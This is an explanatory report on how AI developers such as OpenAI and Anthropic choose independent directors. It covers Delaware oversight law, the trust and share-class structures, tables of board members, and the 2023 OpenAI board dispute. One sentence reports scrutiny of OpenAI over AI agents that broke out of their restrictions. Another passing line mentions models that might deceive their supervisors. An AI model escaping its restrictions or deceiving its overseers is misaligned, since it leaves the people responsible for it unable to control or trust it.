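# Choosing independent directors for AI companies: neutrality, expertise and political prominence

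## What is an independent director, and what is the job?

A board of directors is the group of people with legal authority over a company. An independent director is a board member who does not work for the company and has no tie to it that would compromise their judgement. Companies appoint them so that someone other than management checks what management does.

The developers of advanced AI have grown from small research groups into some of the most valuable companies in the world, and their decisions affect many people who own no shares in them. Critics worry that these companies choose outside directors for their fame or apparent neutrality, and that such directors lack the skill to oversee a company. Judging that worry requires knowing what a board does and what the law expects of its members.

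### What a board decides

Most large American companies register in Delaware, so Delaware law supplies most of the rules. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts the business of every corporation under the direction of its board. In practice the board itself decides few things. Allen (1996), then head of Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, named the main ones in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*: mergers, changes in the capital structure, fundamental changes in the business, and the appointment and pay of the chief executive. The board can normally dismiss the chief executive too. Officers and employees decide nearly everything else, and the board supervises them.

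Directors act by vote. Unless the company's charter or bylaws require more, decisions need a majority of the directors present at a meeting with a quorum, so one director cannot order anything alone. The board may delegate much of its work to committees of directors. Shareholders elect directors, and the holders of a majority of the shares can ordinarily remove one without giving a reason. The charter can change these rules, for example by letting one class of shareholders fill certain seats or by giving some directors more votes than others.

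Several other people around a company resemble directors but lack their powers. Executives run the company day to day and answer to the board, though one or two of them usually sit on it as well, as inside directors. A board observer attends meetings and cannot vote. An advisory council offers opinions that the company is free to ignore. Trustees hold powers on behalf of other people or for a stated purpose. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of its directors, and those directors then govern the company. (Nonprofit organisations often call their own directors trustees, which confuses matters.)

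### Care, loyalty and oversight

Directors owe the corporation and its shareholders a duty of care and a duty of loyalty, as the State of Delaware explains in *The Delaware Way*. Care means informing themselves and deliberating before they make a decision. Loyalty means acting in good faith and putting the company's interests ahead of their own.

Courts enforce the duty of care lightly. Under the business judgment rule, judges review how directors reached a decision but not its merits. Allen wrote that a judge may think a decision "stupid" or "egregious" and still be unable to hold the directors liable, so long as they followed a rational process or tried in good faith to advance the company's interests. He quoted Learned Hand, a federal judge who had excused a director whose experience had not prepared him for the job: "Directors are not specialists like lawyers or doctors." Hand reasoned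 that the shareholders had chosen the man and could hardly complain about their choice. The Delaware Code also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, or from experts whom the company selected with reasonable care. A charter may set qualifications for directors, but no general rule requires it to. So the law does very little to make a company choose directors who understand its business, and that responsibility falls to whoever holds the appointing power, the legal right to elect or remove directors.

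It is harder to judge directors who made no decision because nobody told them about a problem. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion had no duty to run a "corporate system of espionage" against their own staff. Allen read that ruling narrowly in a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company. Caremark had contracts that paid doctors, some of whom prescribed its products to patients on government insurance. It pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid out about $250 million in all, and shareholders sued the directors on its behalf. Allen concluded that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has an information and reporting system they consider adequate, but that only "a sustained or systematic failure" to exercise oversight would make them liable. He defended this test, which is demanding for plaintiffs, by arguing that it keeps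 qualified people willing to serve. Caremark's directors had auditors, an ethics committee and written policies, and Allen called the claims against them extremely weak and approved a modest settlement.

The duty became more specific in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), a Delaware Supreme Court decision about Blue Bell Creameries, which made almost nothing but ice cream. In 2015 an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in its products killed three people, and the company recalled everything it sold. A shareholder alleged that the board had no committee on food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule that management report on it. The company received ten positive tests for listeria during 2014. The minutes of that year's board meetings recorded no discussion of them, though they did record that an outside sanitation audit "went well". The directors argued that Blue Bell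 followed federal and state rules, issued safety manuals and commissioned audits. Strine rejected this argument because all of that happened at the management level. He wrote that a board must itself try to set up a reasonable system for monitoring an issue "intrinsically critical" to the business.

The Blue Bell ruling let a shareholder's lawsuit continue, on allegations that the court had to read in the shareholder's favour. The court did not find any director liable, and it asked whether the board had tried to build a reporting system, not how well any system worked. *2024 Caremark Developments*, a lawyers' summary of the law on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says directors can breach the duty by setting up no reporting system at all, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it.

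Few plaintiffs get as far as the Blue Bell shareholder did. Allen thought their theory "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Strine agreed, and cited cases that courts had dismissed because the board had some system in place, including those against a bank that had paid $50 million in fines, General Motors after customers had died, and Citigroup after it had lost billions on subprime mortgages. Lawyers writing on JD Supra, a legal news site, called the Blue Bell claim a rare example of one that survived. The Delaware Supreme Court later revived oversight claims over the part that AmerisourceBergen, a drug distributor, played in the opioid crisis. Still, a board can do much to meet the duty by having a committee, scheduling regular reports and recording both in its minutes. Courts rarely consider whether the board's members understand the reports.

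### Why outsiders came to fill the board

Independent directors held about 20% of board seats at large public companies in 1950 and about 75% in 2005, according to Gordon (2007), *The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States, 1950-2005*. He combined studies that classified directors differently, and he thinks the resulting figures probably understate the increase.

In the 1950s the chief executive typically chose the board, filling it with senior officers, the company's banker or lawyer, and a few agreeable outsiders. The board's job was to advise him. Two events in the 1970s discredited this arrangement. First, the Penn Central railroad collapsed, and its directors turned out to have had little idea of its condition and to have approved over $100 million in dividends in the previous two years. Then the Watergate investigations uncovered illegal campaign contributions and probable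 bribes to foreign officials. More than fifty companies faced prosecution or enforcement action, and another 400 admitted to payments of their own. Outside directors had generally known nothing about the payments. Reformers wanted boards that would monitor management, and "independent director" became the term for someone who could do that.

Managers mostly disliked independent boards until the 1980s, when they found that such boards helped protect against hostile takeovers. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress required public companies to have only independent directors on their audit committees, and the New York Stock Exchange required most listed companies to have majority-independent boards.

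Gordon finds that two longer trends underlie these events. Companies came to treat shareholders' wealth as their purpose, and insiders were badly placed to insist on it. Share prices also became more informative, so an outsider could judge a chief executive by the price without knowing the business from within. Gordon reviewed the research and found no convincing evidence that companies with more independent directors perform better. He suspects that the gains spread across the whole economy, so comparing companies would miss them.

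Independent directors have two jobs, monitoring and advising. These are hard to combine because a chief executive will confide more readily in an adviser than in someone who decides whether to dismiss him.

### Three legal terms

Formal independence means passing the tests of a stock exchange or a statute, whatever the director's real loyalties. The Delaware Code presumes that a listed company's director who passes the exchange's tests is disinterested in any transaction to which the director is not a party. A challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome the presumption. These tests can miss friendship and gratitude, though judges sometimes weigh them. In the Blue Bell case, Strine doubted that one director could impartially decide whether to sue the chief executive, because the executive's family had made the director's career and led a campaign to name a college building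 after him.

A controlled company is a listed company in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. The stock exchange lets it skip some independence rules, including the requirement that most directors be independent. Delaware law has a separate test, which treats a holder with as little as a third of the votes as controlling if the holder also has managerial power equivalent to a majority owner's.

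A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Only shareholders, not the people affected, can sue to enforce this duty, and only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

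### What is different at an AI developer

Much of the harm that an AI system might do would fall on people who hold no shares in its developer, and company law gives them little help. Even in the Blue Bell case, the plaintiff was a shareholder suing over the company's losses, though Strine called those losses less consequential than the deaths. Nili (2023) observed that directors increasingly have the task of preventing misconduct even when it would benefit shareholders. An AI developer's board faces an acute version of this problem, since an early release may be profitable and still be dangerous to everyone else.

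The public benefit form gives directors room to act on this, and the first ruling on how much came in July 2026, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). MPower Financing, which lends to international students, had accepted a rescue loan that could raise two lenders' combined stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other shareholders complained that the independent directors who approved the loan had not searched hard enough for a better deal. In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this rule does not bind directors who must balance three interests, and he dismissed the suit. The statute protects such directors if their decision is informed and disinterested, and a sensible person could have approved it. The plaintiffs had conceded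 that the directors were disinterested, and had never alleged that they failed to inform themselves about the public benefit. Directors of a public benefit corporation are thus freer than others to put safety ahead of price, but they are also free not to, so more depends on who the directors are.

The facts are also harder to judge. A layman can understand a positive listeria test, but it takes training to read the results of a test for whether a model would help someone build a weapon or deceive the people supervising it. Management also runs or commissions most of these tests and writes the summary. Strine gave quarterly or twice-yearly sessions as examples of a regular schedule for food safety, but an AI developer can finish, test and release a model between one quarterly meeting and the next. The share price does not help much either. On Gordon's account, it let outsiders monitor a company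 easily, but a company whose shares do not trade has no share price, and a traded company's price reflects harm to outsiders only so far as investors expect the company to pay for it. The information cost, meaning how hard it is for an outsider to learn enough to judge the company, is therefore high.

### Four qualities in a candidate

Suppose management wants to release a new model in ten days, before one set of safety tests is finished, and four candidates are competing for an empty board seat.

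The first is a retired judge who owns no shares, has no friends in the company and has never taken a side on how fast AI should advance. She is neutral, meaning she has no financial, personal or ideological stake that favours one side in the board's decisions. She would hear everyone fairly, but she would have to trust the people who want to release the model when they say the missing tests do not matter.

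Expertise is the knowledge that lets a director judge what management reports. Depending on the issue, that might be knowledge of AI, security, finance or law. A professor who has spent years testing AI models sees at once which tests are missing and why the completed ones do not make up for them. But he consults for one of the company's suppliers, and he has never had to persuade a group.

A director who used to chair a hospital chain's audit committee may know little about AI but still have oversight skill, which is the ability to question management, obtain information and make a board act. She asks who ran the tests and insists on hearing from that person without the chief executive present. She refuses to vote on papers that arrived the night before, and she calls two colleagues before the meeting to make sure her motion to postpone has enough votes.

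The last candidate is a former foreign minister with political prominence, which is public standing that comes from government office or from closeness to those in power. Regulators return his calls, he can tell the board how governments would react to an accident, and his name alone reassures investors. But he knows no more than the judge about whether the unfinished tests matter, and some of the officials he hopes to stay close to may want the model released.

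## Who chooses the directors of the leading AI companies, and whom have they chosen?

Whether a board seat goes to a judge, a professor, an audit chair or a former minister depends on who has the power to fill it. At most listed companies, the board nominates candidates and the shareholders approve them, usually unopposed. The leading AI developers depart from this in different ways. OpenAI's directors choose their own successors. At Anthropic, a group of trustees chooses some directors and the founders choose the others. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes.

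### How a start-up's board grows

Start-ups tend to build their boards in the same order. The founders hold the seats at first. When a venture capital firm, which buys stakes in young companies, invests, it usually asks for a seat, and the firms that lead later rounds of investment ask for seats too. Neither the founders nor the investors like to leave the other side with a majority, so they often agree on an outsider for the remaining seat. A board of two founders, two investors and one independent director is a common result.

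In *Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle*, first circulated in 2020, the economists Michael Ewens and Nadya Malenko studied how boards changed at American companies that had taken venture capital. Founders controlled the typical board early on. The median board gained an independent director after the second round of financing. Neither founders nor investors had a majority at that stage, so the independent director could settle disputes between them. Investors took control in later rounds, but the independent directors stayed. Stock exchange rules do not apply to private companies, so founders and investors must have had their own reasons for wanting these directors. Ewens and Malenko conclude that independent directors mediate between founders and investors and also advise the company.

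*The Role of Independent Directors in Startup Firms*, a 2010 paper by the law professor Brian Broughman, explains why investors and founders would both accept an independent director as a tie-breaker. Suppose investors have put $25 million into a company, own half of it, and have the right to get their money back first in a sale. A buyer offers $30 million, which would give the investors $25 million and the founders $5 million. If the company carries on instead, it has a 40% chance of being worth $100 million and will otherwise be worth nothing. Carrying on is worth $40 million on average, more than the offer, but the investors' half is only $20 million, so they would rather sell. If the chance of success were 20%, carrying on would be worth $20 million on average, less than the offer, but the founders' half would be $10 million, so they would rather carry on. A board controlled by investors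 would sell in both cases, while one controlled by founders would carry on in both. An independent director with the deciding vote can pick the better course each time. Since both sides know this, they also have reason to make moderate proposals.

The argument holds only if neither side has won over the independent director. A venture capital firm that fills seats at dozens of companies can offer a director more favours than a founder with one company can. Even a perfectly fair tie-breaker is fair only to two groups of owners who disagree about money. Nobody on the board represents people outside the company, whose interests matter so much when the product is advanced AI.

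A company that plans to list its shares has to rebuild its board again. The stock exchange's independence rules will apply to it, though it generally has a year to appoint a majority of independent directors. The members of its audit committee must also be able to read financial statements. Companies therefore look for directors who have run, financed or audited a listed company, and early investors start to leave the board.

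### How a search runs

A board normally leaves the search for a new director to its nominating committee, a few directors who propose candidates to the rest. The committee often starts with a grid showing which current directors know subjects such as finance, technology and regulation, then looks for candidates who would fill the gaps. It may hire a recruiting firm to find candidates, and directors and large investors also suggest people. Committee members and the chief executive interview a handful of them, lawyers check for conflicts of interest, and the full board votes. A board can usually fill a vacancy between annual meetings without asking shareholders.

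Such a grid shows which subjects a director knows, but not how well. A tick under "technology" can mean that someone once ran a telephone company or that they train neural networks. The grid also has no column for skill at oversight. Colleagues learn by working with someone whether that person will press a chief executive for an answer, so directors have a legitimate reason to favor people they already know.

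Boards rely heavily on their members' professional connections when choosing directors. In *Director Appointments*, Jie Cai, Tu Nguyen and Ralph Walkling examined about 9,800 appointments at American listed companies between 2003 and 2014. About 69% of the new directors had professional ties to someone already on the board, although people with such ties made up only 13% of the potential candidates. Most of these were ordinary companies, but the pool of people who understand advanced AI is far smaller, so ties among them are probably closer.

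### OpenAI's directors choose their successors

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has no shareholders, and its existing directors elect new ones. They also appoint and can remove the directors of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. Most of the Foundation's directors sit on the Group's board as well. The Foundation owned about a quarter of the Group after a restructuring in October 2025, but special voting rights give it power over the Group's board regardless of the size of its stake. Microsoft, which had a slightly larger stake after the restructuring, has no such rights.

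The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit elect new members themselves, which protects them from investors who want faster growth. It also means that no outside voters can replace the board if it becomes complacent or too fond of the chief executive, Sam Altman, who also votes on new members. The directors dismissed Altman in 2023 and soon had to take him back. Adam D'Angelo is the only current outside director who was on the board before that dispute.

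The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, can hold the Foundation to its purpose, and OpenAI agreed the terms of its restructuring with them. One expert told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to list its shares at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. This is speculation, as OpenAI has not listed its shares. Under the current structure, people who bought shares in OpenAI Group would have no vote on its directors.

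OpenAI's directors added two bankers, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to the boards of both the Foundation and the Group, the company announced on 21 July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Vélez founded Nubank, a digital bank based in São Paulo, in 2013 and still runs it. Vince is chairman and chief executive of BNY, an American bank more than 240 years old that mainly holds securities for other institutions. He became chief executive in 2022, after more than 25 years at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. The two appointments brought the board to ten members, according to 金融界's *OpenAI新增两名金融资深董事，董事会扩至10人，IPO步伐再加快* (2026), a machine-written item on a Chinese finance site whose count agrees with the names of the directors.

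Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, praised the two as leaders who had used technology to reshape financial services, and said their experience would matter as OpenAI served more businesses and people. He gave no other reason. Dina inferred another reason from the timing. Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI was considering a listing as early as 2027, and Dina called the appointments the clearest sign so far from the company's governance that a listing was coming.

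The evidence for that reading is circumstantial but fairly good. Both men run listed companies and answer to bank regulators, and a company going public needs directors who can examine accounts. OpenAI already had an experienced investor, Adebayo Ogunlesi, on its board, so choosing two more people from finance together looks like preparation for a listing rather than an attempt to fill a gap.

They are still useful, because an AI developer's board needs financial expertise, among other things. Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A director who has watched a bank manage its debts can ask whether revenue will arrive in time to cover those commitments. But Vélez and Vince start with about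 as much expertise as the judge or the foreign minister in deciding whether a model is safe to release, and both also have banks to run.

By contrast, the Foundation's directors next added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI until 2021. When they appointed him in September, the company faced renewed scrutiny over AI agents that had broken out of their restrictions (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*).

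### Anthropic divides the seats

Anthropic went public first. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). To sell the shares, the company had to publish a prospectus describing them to buyers. The prospectus is part of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which sets out five classes of share.

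| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share; 49.9% of the general vote in all | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
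| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On a few matters only | None |

Classes F and T each consist of a single share, and together these two shares determine who sits on the board. Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, Financial Express reported, citing the amended prospectus. Four founders can therefore decide how to cast 50.1% of the votes at a shareholders' meeting, which is enough to elect every director whom the trust does not choose. Holders of Class A shares cannot outvote them, however many shares they buy.

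*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports several rules that govern this power. If most of the founders cannot agree, Founder LLC must split its votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders did. New shares cannot dilute the 50.1%. Founders keep a say even after giving away 98% of their own shares, and all seven have pledged to give away 80%. The Class F share disappears once the company has had fewer than three of the founders for 90 days.

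At that point the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three years, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Large American companies have mostly replaced such staggered terms with annual elections for all directors this century. With only one group up for election each year, shareholders would need at least two elections to replace a majority of directors, which slows down both hostile buyers and shareholders with legitimate complaints.

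#### The seven seats

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan for the trust to elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three. Time and fundraising milestones would trigger each step. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust's share to four.

Just before the listing, Anthropic's common shareholders elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, who chairs the board. Investors with preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. The trust chose Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft. The trust's fourth seat was empty. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out who had chosen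 each director from the company's charter. Anthropic had not said who appointed Liddell, so loops inferred it by elimination.

When Narasimhan joined in April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now made up a majority. They lost that majority in May, when Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent and another of the trust's choices, resigned, leaving a vacancy and three directors on each side. As loops reads the charter, the chief executive breaks a tie, provided he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter.

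If Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan had wanted to postpone a model that summer and the other three had wanted to release it, Dario Amodei's casting vote would have decided the matter. If the vote had been on whether to dismiss him, he would have had a conflict of interest, and a tied motion would presumably have failed. So for months after the trust reached its majority, Anthropic's management had the advantage in any vote that split this way. Directors do not always vote with whoever appointed them, though, and no such split is publicly known.

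On 4 November, about two weeks before the listing, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* still named only six directors. By then the rules had also changed. The Tech Portal says the trust's single share elects four of the seven directors, and the prospectus says the trust "generally" has authority to choose a majority. But according to an Associated Press story retold in Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust directly elects only three, and the other shareholders, dominated by the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

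As in a start-up, the deciding seat goes to someone both sides can accept, but here the sides are founders and trustees, and the trustees have no money at stake. On Broughman's logic that could work well, since neither side could fill the seat with a loyalist. The seat could also stay empty while the sides disagree. Whether a long vacancy favours management depends on whether the chief executive's casting vote survived the listing. That is unclear, because loops described the charter in force in October and expected Anthropic to amend it again.

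Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors to control nominations, but Anthropic is exempt because it is a controlled company. It has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee, KSL reported. Its audit and pay committees consist entirely of independent directors, and most of the board is independent. The exemption is narrow, but it gives Amodei a say in who fills the seventh seat, and that director's vote may decide whether the board overrules her.

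#### Who chooses the trustees

The trust has five seats. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes its members as people with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic chose the first five in 2023. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors without shareholders, so at this level Anthropic works much as OpenAI does.

Only one founding trustee remains, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust. Paul Christiano, another founding trustee, is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Richard Fontaine, head of the think tank Center for a New American Security, joined in 2025, and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026. In October the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs filled one of two open places, and the other has been vacant since August,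 when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left for an executive job at Anthropic, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

Trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they act only by electing and removing directors, who must then decide for themselves. The trust also advises the company, and loops found that the charter required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Such notice is useful only if the trustees have directors who will act on it.

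The weak point has long been the trust agreement, the contract that governs the trust. An older critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that such an agreement could easily leave the trustees without practical power, even if nobody intended it, because their whole purpose is to act against people with huge financial incentives. In October, loops was still asking Anthropic to publish the agreement and a separate voting agreement that might bind the trust's choices.

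Outsiders did know that the trust could be overridden. The 2023 design let a large majority of stockholders amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and in June 2026 Fortune still said investors held a "kill switch". After the listing, the power to override the trust seems to have passed mainly to the founders. According to an NPR report retold in Head Topics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), dissolving the trust takes the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights.

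Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that in a fight over the safety of a new model, the founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their powers. The new rule makes this harder, since any one founder can block such a move. It protects the trust well against outside investors or a founder who has fallen out with the rest, but poorly in the case Tallarita describes, where all seven founders believe the trustees are wrong.

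### Companies where founders hold the votes

Founder control is common in technology. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of share, which can give founders extra votes, according to data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, that Lichtenberg cites. Among all companies that listed, 41% did, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Ritter also found that technology companies listed since 1980 with several share classes beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. Investors may reasonably conclude that founder control has not cost them money. But the figures measure share prices, not whether founders choose directors who would stop a dangerous product. Strong founders may also be best able to insist on extra votes, in which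 case the shares would have done well anyway.

Meta is the clearest example of a chief executive who controls the board that supervises him. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, owns shares that carry ten votes each and has about three-fifths of all the votes. He can elect or remove any director on his own, so Meta's outside directors, who may be as able as those at other companies, depend on him for their seats.

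xAI, the developer of the Grok models, no longer stands alone. Elon Musk merged it with his rocket company SpaceX, as Arroyo (2026), in *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*, noted, and SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026. The directors who answer for xAI's models are therefore those of a company that also launches rockets and runs a satellite network, and Musk went into the merger with a large majority of SpaceX's votes. A director whom a company recruits to oversee rockets needs a different set of skills from one who has to question safety tests on a language model.

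Alphabet, which owns Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, comes closest to ordinary practice. Every director stands for election each year, and outside shareholders have some influence over the result. They have little when the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, disagree with them, because the two hold shares with ten votes each and together have about half of the total votes. Google DeepMind has no separately elected public board, so Alphabet's directors oversee it along with the company's search, advertising and cloud businesses.

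Younger companies can give the founder control of the board. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 and is its chief executive. Journalists reported that year that her vote on its board would outweigh all the other directors' votes combined, which Delaware law allows. Independent directors there can ask questions and argue but, if those reports are right, can never outvote her.

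### Who sits in the seats

The table covers the OpenAI Foundation's board as of September 2026, Anthropic's board as of early November and its trustees as of late October. For directors chosen by Anthropic's shareholders, the table shows who elected them under the rules that applied before the listing.

| Person | Chosen by | Since | Main background |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI Foundation** | | | |
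| Bret Taylor (chair) | Foundation's directors | 2023 | Software executive |
| Sam Altman | Foundation's directors | 2024 (returned) | OpenAI's chief executive |
| Adam D'Angelo | Foundation's directors | 2018 | Software founder |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Foundation's directors | 2024 | Physician, former head of the Gates Foundation |
| Nicole Seligman | Foundation's directors | 2024 | Lawyer, former Sony executive |
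| Paul Nakasone | Foundation's directors | 2024 | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency |
| Zico Kolter | Foundation's directors | 2024 | Professor of machine learning |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Foundation's directors | 2025 | Infrastructure investor |
| David Vélez | Foundation's directors | 2026 | Bank founder |
| Robin Vince | Foundation's directors | 2026 | Banker |
| Paul Christiano | Foundation's directors | 2026 | AI safety researcher |
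| **Anthropic's board** | | | |
| Daniela Amodei (chair) | Common shareholders | 2021 | Co-founder, Anthropic's president |
| Dario Amodei | Common shareholders | 2021 | Co-founder, AI researcher, Anthropic's chief executive |
| Yasmin Razavi | Preferred shareholders | 2023 | Venture capital investor |
| Reed Hastings | The trust | 2025 | Technology founder |
| Chris Liddell | The trust | 2026 | Corporate finance, former White House official |
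| Vas Narasimhan | The trust | 2026 | Physician, drug company executive |
| Vacant | The trust | – | – |
| **Anthropic's trustees** | | | |
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Anthropic | 2023 | Global health and charity evaluation |
| Richard Fontaine | The trustees | 2025 | National security policy |
| Ben Bernanke | The trustees | 2026 | Economist, former central banker |
| Christopher Stubbs | The trustees | 2026 | Physicist |
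| Vacant | The trustees | – | – |

Besides three executives, the two companies' boards have fourteen outside directors. Five come mainly from finance or investment: Ogunlesi, Vélez, Vince, Razavi and Liddell. Three built or ran technology companies, two are physicians who went on to lead large organisations, two are AI researchers, one is a lawyer and one, Nakasone, is a general. These categories involve some judgement. Liddell was finance chief at Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, but he was also deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House, so he could be grouped with Nakasone as a director from government.

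Nine of the fourteen have been the chief executive of a company or a large foundation, which is roughly what board searches at big companies tend to produce. This background suggests some oversight skill, or at least long experience of reporting to boards. It is much weaker evidence that they can judge whether a safety test was any good.

Both AI researchers are on OpenAI's board. None of Anthropic's four outside directors is an AI researcher, so the director who knows most about the company's models is the chief executive, whom they supervise. The outside directors can hire advisers and question the company's scientists. Narasimhan has also overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry, which is probably the closest anyone on the board has come to deciding when a risky product is ready.

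The trustees who choose most of Anthropic's directors have also included no one from a career in AI safety research since Christiano left. AI safety is one of the four fields in Anthropic's description of the trust. Fontaine covers national security, Bernanke public policy and Shah social enterprise. Stubbs uses AI in his research and has written about whether experiments that rely on it can be repeated, but he made his career in physics.

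## What did the 2023 fight over OpenAI's board show about choosing directors?

Most of OpenAI's present directors hold their seats because of a dispute in November 2023. The board at the time dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on a Friday. By the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving. The directors had spent months before the dispute unable to agree on new colleagues, and it ended with a compromise on outsiders whom both sides could accept.

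### Three empty seats

OpenAI's nonprofit board already elected its own members in 2023. They were unpaid, and OpenAI said each owed a duty to "humanity, not OpenAI investors", as Metz, Mickle and Isaac reported in the New York Times that November. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

Three of the nine people on OpenAI's board at the start of 2023 had left by July. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn, was also a director of Microsoft and had helped to found another AI company. Shivon Zilis was an executive at Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, and has children with Musk, who was setting up a rival to OpenAI that year. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman from Texas, left to run for president. The departures of Hoffman and Zilis removed two clear conflicts of interest, but Hoffman also had the most experience of any director in building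 and financing companies. In Lifeboat Foundation's *These Are The People That Fired OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, an excerpt from a Forbes article, a venture capitalist complains that the board lacked much traditional governance after Hoffman left.

Three of the remaining six directors worked for OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were outsiders. OpenAI said its independent directors held no shares in the company.

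Adam D'Angelo, a former chief technology officer of Facebook, ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Quora's app Poe gave users access to several companies' chatbots, including OpenAI's, so he was both a customer and something of a competitor. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had run GeoSim Systems, a small company that makes 3D city models, had been on the board since 2018. Helen Toner directed strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group on technology policy. She had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had given OpenAI $30 million. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who had been on OpenAI's board until 2021, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Both Toner and McCauley had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Many of its members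 worry about advanced AI.

The outsiders held three of the six votes, so they could block a decision but needed an employee's vote to make one. The next director could therefore break any tie between the two groups. Two people familiar with the discussions told Metz and colleagues that the directors considered four candidates for one seat and could not agree on any of them. The deadlock hardened the division between Altman and Brockman and the other directors. Unlike a start-up's founders and investors, OpenAI's directors had no shared financial reason to agree on a tie-breaker, and nobody outside the board could appoint one for them.

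The vacancies also changed what the board was willing to do. Sutskever said under oath in October 2025 that he had been thinking of removing Altman for at least a year, but had not considered it feasible until the majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The departures of 2023 gave him that majority, though nobody seems to have planned this. Some people at OpenAI may have wanted Altman out even earlier. Three people told Metz and colleagues that the researchers who left to found Anthropic had first asked the board to push him out. Anthropic denied any such attempt.

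### The dispute over Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner and several co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. *Decoding Intentions* criticised the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" on safety that it might have started, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. The paper also praised Anthropic for holding back the release of its chatbot, Claude.

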